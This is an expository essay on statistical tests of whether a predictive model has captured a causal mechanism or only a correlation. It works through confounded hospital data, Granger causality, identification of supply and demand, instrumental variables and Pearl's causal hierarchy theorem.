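# Statistical tests of whether a model grasps a causal mechanism or only a correlation

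## What the claim says and what it must be tested against

A predictive model uses some facts about a case to guess another. It might use a patient's chart to estimate the chance of recovery, or this year's interest rates to estimate next year's inflation. The model may be an equation that an economist fitted to past data, a neural network, or a language model. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts, and a language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Any of these can predict well for two reasons. It may have captured the causal mechanism, which is the process that produces one variable's value from others and keeps operating when something outside the process sets those others. Or it may have learned only which facts tend to accompany the outcome.

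The standard example is a barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the needle and brings the storm, so anyone who watches the needle can forecast storms fairly well, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent one. A forecaster who relies on the needle and one who works from the physics of air pressure may have equally good records for years, and we can't tell them apart from those records until somebody interferes with the barometer.

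This distinction matters most to people who intend to act. *Causality in Economics and Econometrics* (Hoover, 2006) traces the concern in economics back to David Hume, who in the mid-eighteenth century urged writers on interest rates to distinguish "a cause and a concomitant effect" because doing so would help people conduct public affairs. Governments want to know what a tax would do, but they usually have only records of an economy where nobody has tried it. Econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, has worked on this problem for a century, and much of the logic for testing other kinds of model comes from it.

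A test for a causal mechanism always compares the model with an associational predictor, which represents no mechanism and predicts only from patterns of co-occurrence in its training data. Such a predictor can be very large and extremely accurate on cases like those it was trained on.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a disease has a mild form and a severe form, and a hospital's patients are split evenly between the two. Doctors prefer to treat the patients who look worst.

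| | Share of patients | Share who get treatment | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In both rows, treatment adds 0.1 to the chance of recovery. Of 1,000 patients, 500 get the treatment. They include 400 severe patients, of whom 160 recover, and 100 mild ones, of whom 90 recover, for a total of 250 out of 500, or 0.50. The 500 untreated patients include 100 severe ones, of whom 30 recover, and 400 mild ones, of whom 320 recover, for a total of 350 out of 500, or 0.70. When severity is ignored, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, although the treatment helps both groups.

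Severity explains this pattern. It is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Severe illness makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely, and this outweighs the treatment's benefit.

If the hospital treated everyone, 200 of the 500 severe patients and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, a rate of 0.65. If it treated no one, 150 and 400 would recover, a rate of 0.55. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 0.10, while the raw comparison shows a loss of 0.20. An associational predictor trained only on treatment and outcome would predict recovery rates of 0.50 with treatment and 0.70 without it. These predictions would be accurate for new patients as long as doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way, but they would wrongly suggest that treatment reduces recovery.

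### Seeing, setting and looking back

A structural causal model (SCM) writes all this down as a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the way that variable comes from its direct causes and a noise term. For the hospital, let S be 1 for a severe case, T be 1 for treatment and R be 1 for recovery. Let each U be an independent random number between 0 and 1, standing for everything the model leaves out:

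- S = 1 if U_S < 0.5
- T = 1 if U_T < 0.2 + 0.6S
- R = 1 if U_R < 0.8 + 0.1T − 0.5S

An intervention, written do(T = 1), sets T to 1 from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations this means deleting the second line, writing T = 1 in its place and leaving the rest alone. Severity no longer has any say in who gets treatment. The difference from merely observing T = 1 then comes down to a change of weights:

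- Observed: P(R = 1 | T = 1) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.50
- Set: P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

Both lines use the same recovery rates, 0.4 and 0.9. The observed figure weights them by how common severe and mild cases are *among treated patients*, while the other figure weights them by how common those cases are among all patients. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains that observing restricts attention to a sub-population, whereas acting concerns the total population.

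The second calculation is right only if severity is the sole common cause of treatment and recovery. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that no test on the data can check this assumption when three variables are arranged this way. If doctors also held treatment back from frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, 0.65 would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the table.

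Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to build this framework, sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a patient is to recover given that she had the treatment. The second, intervention, covers what happens if someone acts, such as when the hospital decides to treat everyone. The third and highest, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. An example is whether a severe patient who had the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it.

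Her recovery is evidence about her U_R, the unrecorded factors that made her likely to recover, so the answer for her may differ from 0.3, the recovery rate for untreated severe patients. The equations above give one answer. Other equations, in which the noise enters differently, would reproduce every recovery rate in the table but give another answer. Information from a lower level generally does not answer questions at a higher one, a limit that a later theorem made exact. But an SCM that answers counterfactual questions also answers the other two kinds.

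### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a model "understands" how the hospital's treatment works may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a model grasps a causal mechanism may mean that it answers causal questions correctly. For example, it returns 0.65 when asked what would happen if doctors treated everyone. This is a claim about outputs, so it could be true of a model that looks up each answer in a stored list.

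They may mean that the model has a reusable internal representation of the mechanism, that is, of how severity, treatment and recovery depend on one another, and that it uses this representation to answer new questions. Suppose the hospital reverses its policy and now treats 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones. The disease and the drug stay the same, as do the recovery rates for treating everyone (0.65) and no one (0.55), but treated patients now recover at a rate of 0.80 and untreated ones at 0.40. Changing one equation in the SCM is enough to produce all these figures, whereas the stored list has to be rewritten.

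Or they may mean that the model can discover a mechanism it was never told. Here the model gets patient records, or the chance to run trials, and must work out that severity drives both treatment and recovery. A student who read this in a textbook may have a good representation of the mechanism without having discovered it. The same may be true of any model whose training data contain written explanations of how things work.

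Conversely, a model might represent the causal mechanism correctly and still answer wrongly because it makes an arithmetic error.

### What knowing a mechanism consists in

The most useful account of causation for a test designer is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist one. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Not every way of changing X counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions: (1) the intervention must completely override X's usual causes, (2) it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, (3) it must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route, and (4) it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A coin toss that decides who gets a drug can meet all four. A doctor who picks patients by how ill they look breaks the third condition, and a pill that works only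 because swallowing it raises the patient's spirits breaks the second.

All of these conditions use causal words, so they cannot define causation in terms of something simpler. Woodward concedes this but argues that the account is still useful, because a tester can know how the treatment came to be set, and what else affects recovery, without yet knowing whether the treatment works. But as Woodward (1997) writes in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, "to test some causal claims we must assume the truth of others", and this is true of every test in this field.

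For Woodward, knowing a mechanism means being able to answer a range of questions about what would happen if things were different. He takes this ability to be both necessary and sufficient for explaining an outcome. His example is the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the field for the wire as it is, and also for the same wire bent into a circle or carrying more charge. The derivation also shows which facts are irrelevant, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Knowing what an outcome does *not* depend on is part of knowing the mechanism, but tests often leave this out.

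The relationship behind such answers must be invariant, which means it stays the same when conditions change, and in particular under at least some interventions, though not necessarily all. An equation that relates a plant's height to water and fertiliser may hold for modest changes in either and fail if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C, but it still describes a cause within its range. A tester therefore has to say over what range the mechanism should hold before treating a failure as strong evidence against the claim.

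Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, adds that a mechanism has parts, each of which can in principle be changed without disturbing the others. The hospital's policy change was of this kind, since it altered the rule for treatment but not the biology of recovery. Woodward's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which normally makes certain enzymes only when lactose is present. One possible explanation is that lactose switches on the enzyme genes directly. In the model proposed by the biologists Jacob and Monod, a repressor protein normally blocks those genes, and a product of lactose disables the repressor. Both explanations fit the correlation between lactose and the enzymes. But cells with a mutation that removes the repressor make the enzymes whether or not lactose is present, as Jacob and Monod's model implies, whereas direct switching gives no reason to expect the enzymes without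 lactose.

An experiment like that is a discriminating item, meaning a test item on which the causal account and its rival predict different answers. Another thousand observations of normal bacteria in lactose would not have helped decide between the two accounts, because both predict the same result there.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects to giving intervention priority over the other signs of causation. The *Causation and Manipulability* entry replies that she offers no uncontroversial case in which relying on the other signs leads to a better judgment. The dispute matters less than it might for testing models, because interventionists accept that passive data can support a causal claim. They hold only that such a claim is about what an intervention would do.

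### Whether right answers are enough

A different objection is that someone could get the answers right and still not understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out several versions. Alison Hills argues that a person can accept on someone's word that one thing holds because of another, yet have only a dim sense of how the two are connected. She says such a person lacks "cognitive control", the ability to work with the connection and draw new inferences from it. For Stephen Grimm, understanding requires the ability to anticipate whether and how a change in one variable will alter the others. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa grant that understanding takes abilities but deny that these are special, since ordinary knowledge takes abilities too.

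A test can address much of this complaint by collecting more answers from the model, on both new and altered cases. Those answers bear directly on the claim that the model has a reusable representation.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could behave identically, and would do so given any other inputs, yet differ in the processing that produces the behaviour. He thinks this difference bears on whether the behaviour is intelligent. To support this, he imagines a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

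If Block is right, no list of questions, however long, could prove that a model represents the mechanism. Testing could still make it very hard to believe that the model is reading its answers from a stored list. For example, if a system has 20 yes-or-no variables and a tester can leave each one alone, set it to yes or set it to no, there are about 3.5 billion possible interventions. A model that does well on a random sample of them is unlikely to be using such a list. Without a test like this, someone has to look inside the model. The more modest claim that the model answers correctly is only about behaviour, so it avoids this problem.

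### The rival must be likely to fail

According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Agreement between the hypothesis and the data is weak evidence if they would have agreed even if the hypothesis were false.

A model's success on a test counts as evidence that it has captured the causal mechanism only if a predictor that relies on correlations alone would probably have failed the same test.

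The hospital example shows how easy it is to break the rule without noticing. Asking what share of treated patients recover obviously breaks it, because the SCM and the associational predictor both return 0.50. Asking how likely a *severe* patient is to recover if doctors decide to treat her breaks it less obviously. The question is worded as one about an intervention, but an associational predictor with severity in its training data can get the answer, 0.4, from the records, because treated and untreated severe patients differ in nothing else that affects recovery. Asking what would happen if the hospital treated everyone does separate the two models, provided that the associational predictor simply returns the recovery rate of treated patients. It then gives 0.50, while the SCM gives 0.65.

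Another question is simply whether the treatment helps. An associational predictor working from the pooled records gets this wrong, so a model that answers "yes" seems to deserve some credit. But a model could also pass by answering "yes" about every treatment, which would be a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Mayo warns in general against inferring too much from this kind of success. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it barely tests the hypothesis that 90% are white, since many other percentages would also make a white swan likely. Similarly, ruling out the associational predictor does not rule out the shortcut. The remedy in the hospital's case is to include treatments that harm and treatments that do nothing, and to ask for the size of the effect as well as its direction.

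The probability in the rule depends on the whole procedure, including how the tester chose the items. A tester who tries fifty versions of a question and reports the one on which the model did best has given the associational predictor fifty chances to pass. Some Bayesian statisticians disagree with Mayo and hold that once the data are collected, only their probability under each hypothesis matters. How to turn a pass into a numerical weight of evidence depends partly on which view is right, but on either view, an item that both hypotheses predict equally well gives no support for a mechanism.

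Mayo's requirement applies to failures as well. A wrong answer is evidence that a model lacks the mechanism only if a model that had it would probably have answered correctly. Suppose neither the question about treating everyone nor anything else the model has been given includes the fact that half the patients are severe. Then even a model that had learned the SCM's other two equations perfectly could not derive the correct answer of 0.65.

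## Why forecasting success and Granger tests are not enough

Suppose an economist predicts inflation from its own history, then adds past interest rates and finds that her errors shrink. This improvement might seem to be stronger evidence of a mechanism than accurate forecasts alone, because interest rates moved first and knowing them helped. The econometrician Clive Granger turned this idea into a definition of causation, and the test based on it is now so standard that statistical packages run it automatically.

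Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, calls X a cause of Y if forecasts of Y based on all information up to the present have a smaller error variance than forecasts that leave out the history of X. The direction of causation comes from time alone, on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. Since nobody has all that information, Granger's testable version uses a chosen set of data series, D, and allows only forecasts that are weighted sums of past values. He calls this version "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". It is now usually called Granger causality: X Granger-causes Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y beyond what the other available past data give.

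### How the test works

With n usable quarters of data on X and Y, the steps are:

1. Choose p, the number of past values to use. Four is a common choice for quarterly data.
2. Fit the *restricted* regression, which forecasts Y from its own past: Y(t) = c + a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + error. Add up the squared errors and call the total RSS_R.
3. Fit the *unrestricted* regression, which has the additional terms b₁X(t−1) + … + bₚX(t−p). Call its total RSS_U.
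4. Take as the null hypothesis that b₁ = … = bₚ = 0, so that the past of X adds nothing.
5. Compute F = [(RSS_R − RSS_U) / p] ÷ [RSS_U / (n − 2p − 1)], and reject the null if F is larger than chance alone would make it 95% of the time.

The F statistic is necessary because adding terms nearly always reduces the squared errors a little in the data used for fitting, even if X is pure noise. F compares the reduction per added term with the remaining error variance, and is usually near 1 when X is useless. If 200 quarters and four lags give total squared errors of 120 without X and 110 with it, then F = (10/4) ÷ (110/191), or about 4.3. The 5% threshold is about 2.4, so the economist rejects the null. She can also add other series to both regressions as controls if she adjusts the last term of the formula to match.

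Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, ran Granger tests on American data from 1960 to 2000. Each p-value below is the probability of an F-statistic at least as large as the one observed if the variable did not help to forecast the other. Unemployment helped to forecast inflation (p = 0.02), but the federal funds rate, the interest rate the central bank steers, did not (p = 0.27). The funds rate helped to forecast unemployment (p = 0.01).

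A rejection shows that, over the period studied, past values of X helped to predict Y beyond what the other series in the regression could. A forecaster should therefore keep X, at least while conditions stay the same. A rejection can also count against a theory. *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics* (Cooley and LeRoy, 1985) gives the example of a wide class of finance models in which nothing investors already know should help to predict a security's return. If a published series Granger-causes returns, that is evidence against those models.

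Neither use requires knowing what would happen if someone changed X. According to Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, Granger causality is about predictability, not control, so a finding that money Granger-causes national output does not mean that the central bank can use money to steer the economy.

### A variable that forecasts but has no effect

Let Z be air pressure, which for simplicity varies at random from hour to hour with variance 1. Let X be a slow barometer and Y the strength of the wind, which responds an hour later still:

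- X(t) = Z(t−1)
- Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise, where the noise also has variance 1

Since X(t−1) equals Z(t−2), the wind is the previous barometer reading plus noise. The wind's own past doesn't help forecast it, so the restricted regression has an error variance of 2. Adding one lag of X cuts this to 1. With 200 hours of data, F would be around 197, compared with a threshold of about 3.9.

Jamming the needle at 5 is the intervention do(X = 5). X doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so the wind doesn't change, but the regression would predict a wind of 5.

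Recording air pressure, Z, only partly fixes the error. Once Z(t−2) is among the predictors, the barometer reading X(t−1) adds nothing because it is a copy of Z(t−2), so the barometer no longer Granger-causes the wind. But air pressure likewise adds nothing to a regression that already includes the barometer, so it doesn't Granger-cause the wind either. If the barometer had a little random error of its own, only air pressure would Granger-cause the wind.

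When people act on what they expect, their actions can precede and predict an event without causing it. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, observes that weather forecasts regularly precede the weather, and proposes replacing the term "Granger causality" with "precedence". With stock prices, the test can even get the direction of causation backwards. Suppose investors learn this year what dividend a company will pay next year, and bid the share price up or down accordingly. If each year's dividend is independent of the last, past prices forecast dividends, but past dividends do not help forecast prices. The test then suggests that prices cause dividends, although the expected dividend moved the price and a speculator who pushed the price up would not make the company pay out more.

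### A cause that forecasts nothing

The opposite failure needs a competent policymaker. Let Y be inflation's distance from its target, X the interest rate's distance from its usual level, and W the pressure of demand in the economy, with an average of zero and a variance of 1:

- Y(t) = aX(t−1) + bW(t−1) + noise

If a = −0.5 and b = 1, higher interest rates lower inflation and stronger demand raises it. The central bank sees W and sets X = −(b/a)W = 2W. The two influences then cancel and Y(t) is noise, so no past value of X helps to forecast it. The null hypothesis of the Granger test is therefore true, however much data we collect.

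Yet the interest rate has a strong effect. If the bank held X at 2 regardless of demand, inflation would average 1 point below its target. If it held X at 0, demand would pass straight through to inflation, and the variance of Y would rise from 1 to 2 (taking the noise to have variance 1 as well). Hoover gives the example of a helmsman who moves the rudder to cancel each wave. The ship goes straight, so the rudder's position doesn't predict the ship's course, even though the rudder steers it.

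Real central banks make mistakes, which can help reveal the effect of X on Y. Suppose the bank misses its intended rate by a random amount with variance 0.04. A regression of Y on past X alone would give an estimate of about −0.005, a hundredth of the true effect. If the economist also records W and includes it in the regression, the estimate is correct on average, at −0.5. But X reduces the error variance by only about 1%, so she would need nearly 800 quarters of data, or almost two centuries, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

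Something similar may explain why the American data show no clear link from the funds rate to inflation. When Stock and Watson added assumptions about how the central bank sets rates, the same data implied that a surprise rise of one percentage point eventually lowers inflation by about 0.3 points under one assumed rule and 0.5 under another. The estimates depend heavily on the rule, so they don't prove that the effect exists, but they do show that a p-value of 0.27 is weak evidence against it.

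Cancellation also happens by degrees. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, study a system in which the next value of Y depends on the present values of X and Y and on noise. They measure the response of Y to a typical fluctuation in X, relative to the noise, and compare it with the proportional increase in forecast error when a regression leaves X out:

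Granger measure = response × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between X and Y. When the forecaster drops X, the present value of Y partly substitutes for it, so the forecast loses less accuracy when ρ is closer to 1 or −1. At ρ = 0.9, the Granger measure is only 19% of the response.

In brain scans of ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure was on average 39% lower than the response when they controlled only for the receiving region, and 73% lower when they also controlled for all the other regions. The response figures come from a model fitted to the same scans, so these percentages are differences between two statistics, not errors relative to the truth. Testers usually add controls to protect against confounders, but in this setting extra controls can only shrink the measure of a real influence.

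### The case against reading it causally

Both variables in an economy may affect each other, and partly within the same quarter. Hoover works through that general case. Leaving out the noise and the past of Y, the equations are:

- Y(t) = θX(t) + βX(t−1)
- X(t) = γY(t) + λX(t−1)

The Granger test examines the coefficient on X(t−1). Substituting the equation for X into the one for Y shows that this coefficient is (β + θλ) / (1 − θγ).

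X affects Y if either θ or β differs from zero. If both are zero, so is the coefficient. In a system that contains only these two variables, a non-zero coefficient therefore means that X affects Y, but a coefficient of zero doesn't mean that it has no effect. X may affect Y only within the same quarter and not depend on its own past values (β = λ = 0). Or β may equal −θλ, which Hoover notes is common when somebody is controlling Y as well as possible.

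The economists Rodney Jacobs, Edward Leamer and Michael Ward argued in 1979 that the test is useful only to someone who cares whether an effect is *exactly* zero. When θγ is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, so a negligible effect can produce a large coefficient. Cooley and LeRoy reply that the regression's errors grow with the coefficient, so the test would still probably not reject. This seems to answer the worry about false alarms, but not the reverse problem, which Leamer stresses in his later paper, that a coefficient very near zero is compatible with an effect of any size. He adds that every economic series contains some measurement error, which biases all the coefficients slightly, so with enough data the test will reject almost any null.

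His main complaint, though, is about the choice of controls. Leamer accepts the defence that weather forecasts stop Granger-causing the weather once the regression includes everything the forecaster looked at, but he asks how anyone knows what to include. Nobody would control for the money supply when forecasting rain, because we already have beliefs about what causes rain. Economists are much less sure about money and income. Christopher Sims, the economist who did most to popularise these tests, found in 1972 that money preceded income, but later got the opposite result when he included interest rates. Leamer says we need theory, not just the two series, to tell whether money merely predicts income, as a forecast predicts the weather, or helps cause it, as an approaching area of low pressure does.

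Sims thought the theoretical assumptions behind the large economic models of his day were not credible. To avoid them, he proposed the vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that forecasts each variable from the past values of all the variables. Cooley and LeRoy accept VARs as forecasting tools but object to drawing causal conclusions from them, because two different mechanisms can imply exactly the same distribution of passively observed data (observational equivalence). Such mechanisms give the same forecasts and Granger results but imply different effects of an intervention.

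Cooley and LeRoy also found a gap in Sims's argument about money. Sims had shown that income does not Granger-cause money, and took this as support for a causal reading of the relationship between money and later income. Cooley and LeRoy ask the reader to imagine a central bank that sets the money supply by spinning a roulette wheel. Past income would then be useless for forecasting money, but it could also be useless for other reasons, including the kind of cancellation described above. Sims needed to know whether income affects money *within* the quarter, and a test that uses only past income doesn't settle that.

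The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the general point as "no causes in, no causes out." Her targets include philosophical theories related to Granger's definition, such as Patrick Suppes's theory that causes raise the probability of their effects. Suppes knew that an earlier event can raise the probability of a later one without causing it. As Henschen explains in *Causality and Probability*, Suppes therefore counted something as a genuine cause only if it was a "prima facie" cause and not a spurious one. Cartwright argues that to rule out spurious causes, one must compare cases that are alike in every *other* cause of the effect, and listing those causes requires causal knowledge. Applied to Granger's test, her argument is that the causal conclusion may follow strictly from the premises, but the premises are very demanding. The data must cover every common cause, no effect may occur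 within a single period, and no two influences may cancel out. Economists rarely have good grounds for believing that all these conditions hold.

### When the causal reading is justified

Granger anticipated much of this. In his 1969 paper, he warned that omitting a relevant series can produce "spurious causality", and that an effect delayed by one month will look instantaneous in data recorded every two months. He admitted that his definitions can give "apparently silly answers", and constructed a case in which either of two noisy readings of a hidden series counts as a cause of a third variable, although only the hidden series should. He advised widening the data set to include the hidden series.

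White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, made the requirement precise. They start from equations for how each variable is generated. Roughly, X structurally causes Y if X appears in the equation for Y. They prove that X Granger-causes Y if and only if X structurally causes Y, provided that conditional exogeneity holds. This condition requires, roughly, that the unrecorded influences on Y be unrelated to X among occasions with the same recorded history. Chalak, Lu and White (2010), in *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems*, connect these ideas to an extension of Pearl's framework.

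The barometer fails this condition when the data omit air pressure, which affects both the wind and the barometer's reading. Once the data include pressure, the condition holds and the test correctly stops identifying the barometer as a cause of the wind. The condition would also hold if a central bank set X with a roulette wheel, because nothing else that affects income could have influenced the wheel. In both cases, we know the condition holds because we know how X got its values. Bodik and Pasche (2024), in *Granger Causality in Extremes*, recommend that researchers who cannot credibly rule out hidden confounders call X only a "prima facie" cause, Suppes's term.

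Even so, the Granger test misses the effect of the competent central bank's interest rate. On Bodik and Pasche's definition, X does not directly cause Y if some equation without X would give the same values of Y with probability one. In that economy "Y = noise" is such an equation, so the interest rate doesn't count as a cause, and the Granger test gives the same result. The theorem holds, but only because it defines a cause by how the system actually runs. Bodik and Pasche remark that the difference generally matters only for counterfactual statements, but anyone thinking of replacing the bank's policy needs those statements.

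### Accuracy on new data

An obvious improvement is to test the two regressions on data not used to fit them, an approach Granger himself came to favour. In studying whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) put the most weight on how well their models forecast outside the sample. This guards against a regression that has merely fitted the noise, but not against confounders, because the barometer will forecast next month's wind as well as it did last month's.

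Machine-learning researchers rely on the same kind of evidence when they test a model on held-out data, which they kept back from training. If that data comes from the same source as the training data, it has the same confounders, and an associational predictor can score as well as a model that has the mechanism. A neural network trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately without showing any sign of using Newton's law of gravitation. Researchers also remove an input to see whether accuracy falls, which amounts to comparing an unrestricted model with a restricted one. In the hospital where doctors mostly treated severe cases, the best forecast for a patient whose treatment and severity are both unknown is a 0.60 chance of recovery, with a mean squared error of 0.24. Adding treatment as an input lowers the error to 0.23, even though the resulting forecasts make a helpful drug look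 harmful.

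## Working out what the training data can identify

Records of treatment and outcome alone cannot show what effect the hospital's drug has, because a drug that helps, one that harms and one that does nothing can all produce the same records. So before testing a model, it is useful to check whether its training data could identify the mechanism. If they could not and the model still passes, either its knowledge came from somewhere else, such as an assumption its designers built in, or the test can be passed without knowing the mechanism.

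Economists call this the problem of identification. A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because it concerns what even unlimited data would settle.

### Two curves and one set of prices

The textbook case is a market for a crop. Let P be the price of grain and Q the quantity sold, both measured from their usual levels:

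- Demand: Q = −P + d
- Supply: Q = P + s

Buyers want one unit less for each unit the price rises, and farmers offer one unit more. The demand shock d and the supply shock s are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Setting demand equal to supply gives a price of P = (d − s)/2 and a quantity of Q = (d + s)/2.

An economist who has only prices and quantities might regress Q on P to estimate how buyers respond to price. The regression slope is the covariance of P and Q divided by the variance of P. The covariance is (1 − 1)/4 = 0, so the slope is 0, which is neither the demand slope of −1 nor the supply slope of +1. The slope of 0 is still correct for forecasting, because price in this market gives no information about quantity. In general, the regression slope is the variance of d minus the variance of s, divided by their sum. It equals −1 if only supply moves and +1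 if only demand moves. If both move, it lies between these values and matches neither buyers' nor sellers' response to price.

A better statistical method would not solve this problem. Suppose instead that the demand slope is −2 and the supply slope is 0.5, with shock variances of 2.5 and 0.625. Prices and quantities then have the same distribution as before, which makes the two markets observationally equivalent. Yet a tax of 1 per unit would cut sales by 0.5 in the original market and by 0.4 in the other. Any demand and supply slopes that multiply to −1 fit the data equally well, given suitable shock variances.

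If the economist knew that the two independent shocks had equal variances, only the slopes −1 and +1 would fit. The same data can therefore identify a quantity under one set of assumptions but not under another.

A more believable assumption is that some recorded variable moves only one of the curves. Let W be the weather, which is part of the supply shock s. Weather that adds one unit to supply lowers the price by 0.5 and raises the quantity by 0.5. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1, the demand slope. This is because good weather shifts only the supply curve, so the market moves *along* the demand curve.

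### "Incredible" restrictions

The Cowles Commission, a research group based at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and early 1950s, built the standard theory of identification on this idea. In this theory, each structural equation describes how one part of the economy behaves, such as buyers' demand. Data alone yield only the reduced form, equations that summarise how variables move together under current conditions without separating the mechanisms behind them. In the grain market's reduced form, a unit of good weather goes with a price 0.5 lower and a quantity 0.5 higher. To find the demand slope from these figures, the economist needs a restriction from outside the data, here that weather does not enter the demand equation. Roughly, an equation needs at least one excluded outside variable for each market-determined variable on its right-hand side.

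This was already a theory about interventions. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who worked with the Commission, considered a structural equation identified if it was the only one that stayed invariant under some class of interventions. In a market, the natural interventions are taxes on the product.

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, accepted the logic but called the identification of the large economic models "incredible". He did not dispute that weather affects the supply of grain and barely affects demand. But a large model needs many such assumptions, and economists were adding them one equation at a time. The same households decide how much to work, what to buy and how to save, so anything that influences one of these decisions belongs in principle in the equations for all of them. When modellers left a variable out, they were relying on their own informal psychology rather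 than economic theory.

Sims also found that modelers treated many variables as outside influences only because explaining them would have been too much work. One model, built by the Federal Reserve and MIT, had more than 90 such variables, including government spending and the central bank's lending rate, which both respond to the economy.

Even a good restriction can fail when people act on expectations. A frost in Brazil would trace out American demand for coffee if it shifted only supply. The temperature in Brazil has no effect on how much Americans like coffee, but Americans who read about the frost may stockpile coffee before the price rises, which shifts demand too. If the coffee market has the same slopes as the grain market, and the frost cuts supply by 1 while stockpiling adds 0.5 to demand, the price rises by 0.75 and the quantity falls by 0.25. Dividing the change in quantity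 by the change in price then gives a demand slope of about −0.33 instead of the true −1, and the price and quantity data alone would not reveal the mistake.

Economists can fix this by assuming that the frost affects demand only through the best possible forecast of the price. Sims thought this fix fragile, because it works only if forecasts vary enough. If a firm must hire before it knows demand, and changes in demand are unpredictable, its forecast never changes, so neither does its hiring. Economists then can't learn from its behaviour how it would respond to a different forecast. Thomas Sargent had already shown that rival theories of economic policy can be observationally equivalent within a single regime, which is one reason economists look for evidence in policy changes.

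Sims nevertheless thought the large models were useful for forecasting and even for analysing policy. He objected that their builders claimed to have identified separate mechanisms when they had mostly chosen one of many ways to write down the same correlations. Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, since many settings of their weights can fit the training data equally well.

### Variation from outside

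The weather in the grain market is an instrument, a variable that changes X, affects Y only through X and is unrelated to the other causes of Y. Economists call it a natural experiment when an accident of nature or administration provides something close to an instrument. David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens won the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics for work on cause and effect in such settings (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, *Causal Inference (CI)*, 2023).

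An instrument could make it possible to estimate the drug's effect from the hospital's records even if nobody had written down how ill the patients were. Suppose late deliveries, unrelated to the patients, halve the supply of the drug on some days, and doctors treat half as many people in each group.

| | Share treated | Share who recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 50% | 60% |
| Shortage days | 25% | 57.5% |

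Treatment falls by 25 percentage points and recovery by 2.5. Dividing the fall in recovery by the fall in treatment gives 0.1, the true effect of the drug, whereas the raw comparison between treated and untreated patients gave −0.2. If the drug helped severe patients more than mild ones, the result would be a weighted average of the two effects, with 80% of the weight on severe patients because they make up 80% of the people whose treatment the shortage changes.

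The method fails if the late lorries also carry other medicines, because the shortage would then affect recovery in a second way. It also fails in practice if deliveries hardly change who gets treated, because the estimate is then one tiny, noisy number divided by another.

Anyone judging a forecaster can look for this kind of variation in its training data by checking whether someone set the treatment or policy at random or an outside event changed it. They can also check whether the data included a record of that event. A model trained on the hospital's charts without the delivery dates has the outcomes of a natural experiment but cannot tell which patients were in which arm.

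### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that the confounded markets and hospitals in the examples so far are typical. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any structural causal model (SCM), no level of Pearl's ladder (association, intervention and counterfactuals) collapses into the one below. A level collapses for a given system if every SCM that matches the system on all lower-level facts also matches it on all higher-level facts.

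"Almost" has an exact meaning here. If someone drew SCMs at random from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of drawing one with a collapse would be zero. Exceptions exist, but only between the top two levels. Suppose a fair coin sets X, and Y always copies X. Experiments on this system settle every counterfactual, because there is no noise left to be uncertain about. (Engineers build many devices to behave like this, so "probability zero" doesn't mean that one never meets an exception.)

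For every SCM, without exception, there is another with the same observational distribution that gives different answers about interventions. If the variables depend on one another in any way, the proof uses a second SCM in which a single hidden factor determines all of them and none affects any other. In the hospital example, this factor would produce severity, treatment and recovery in the recorded proportions, and treating everyone would have no effect on severity or recovery. This explanation is implausible, but no quantity of records can rule it out.

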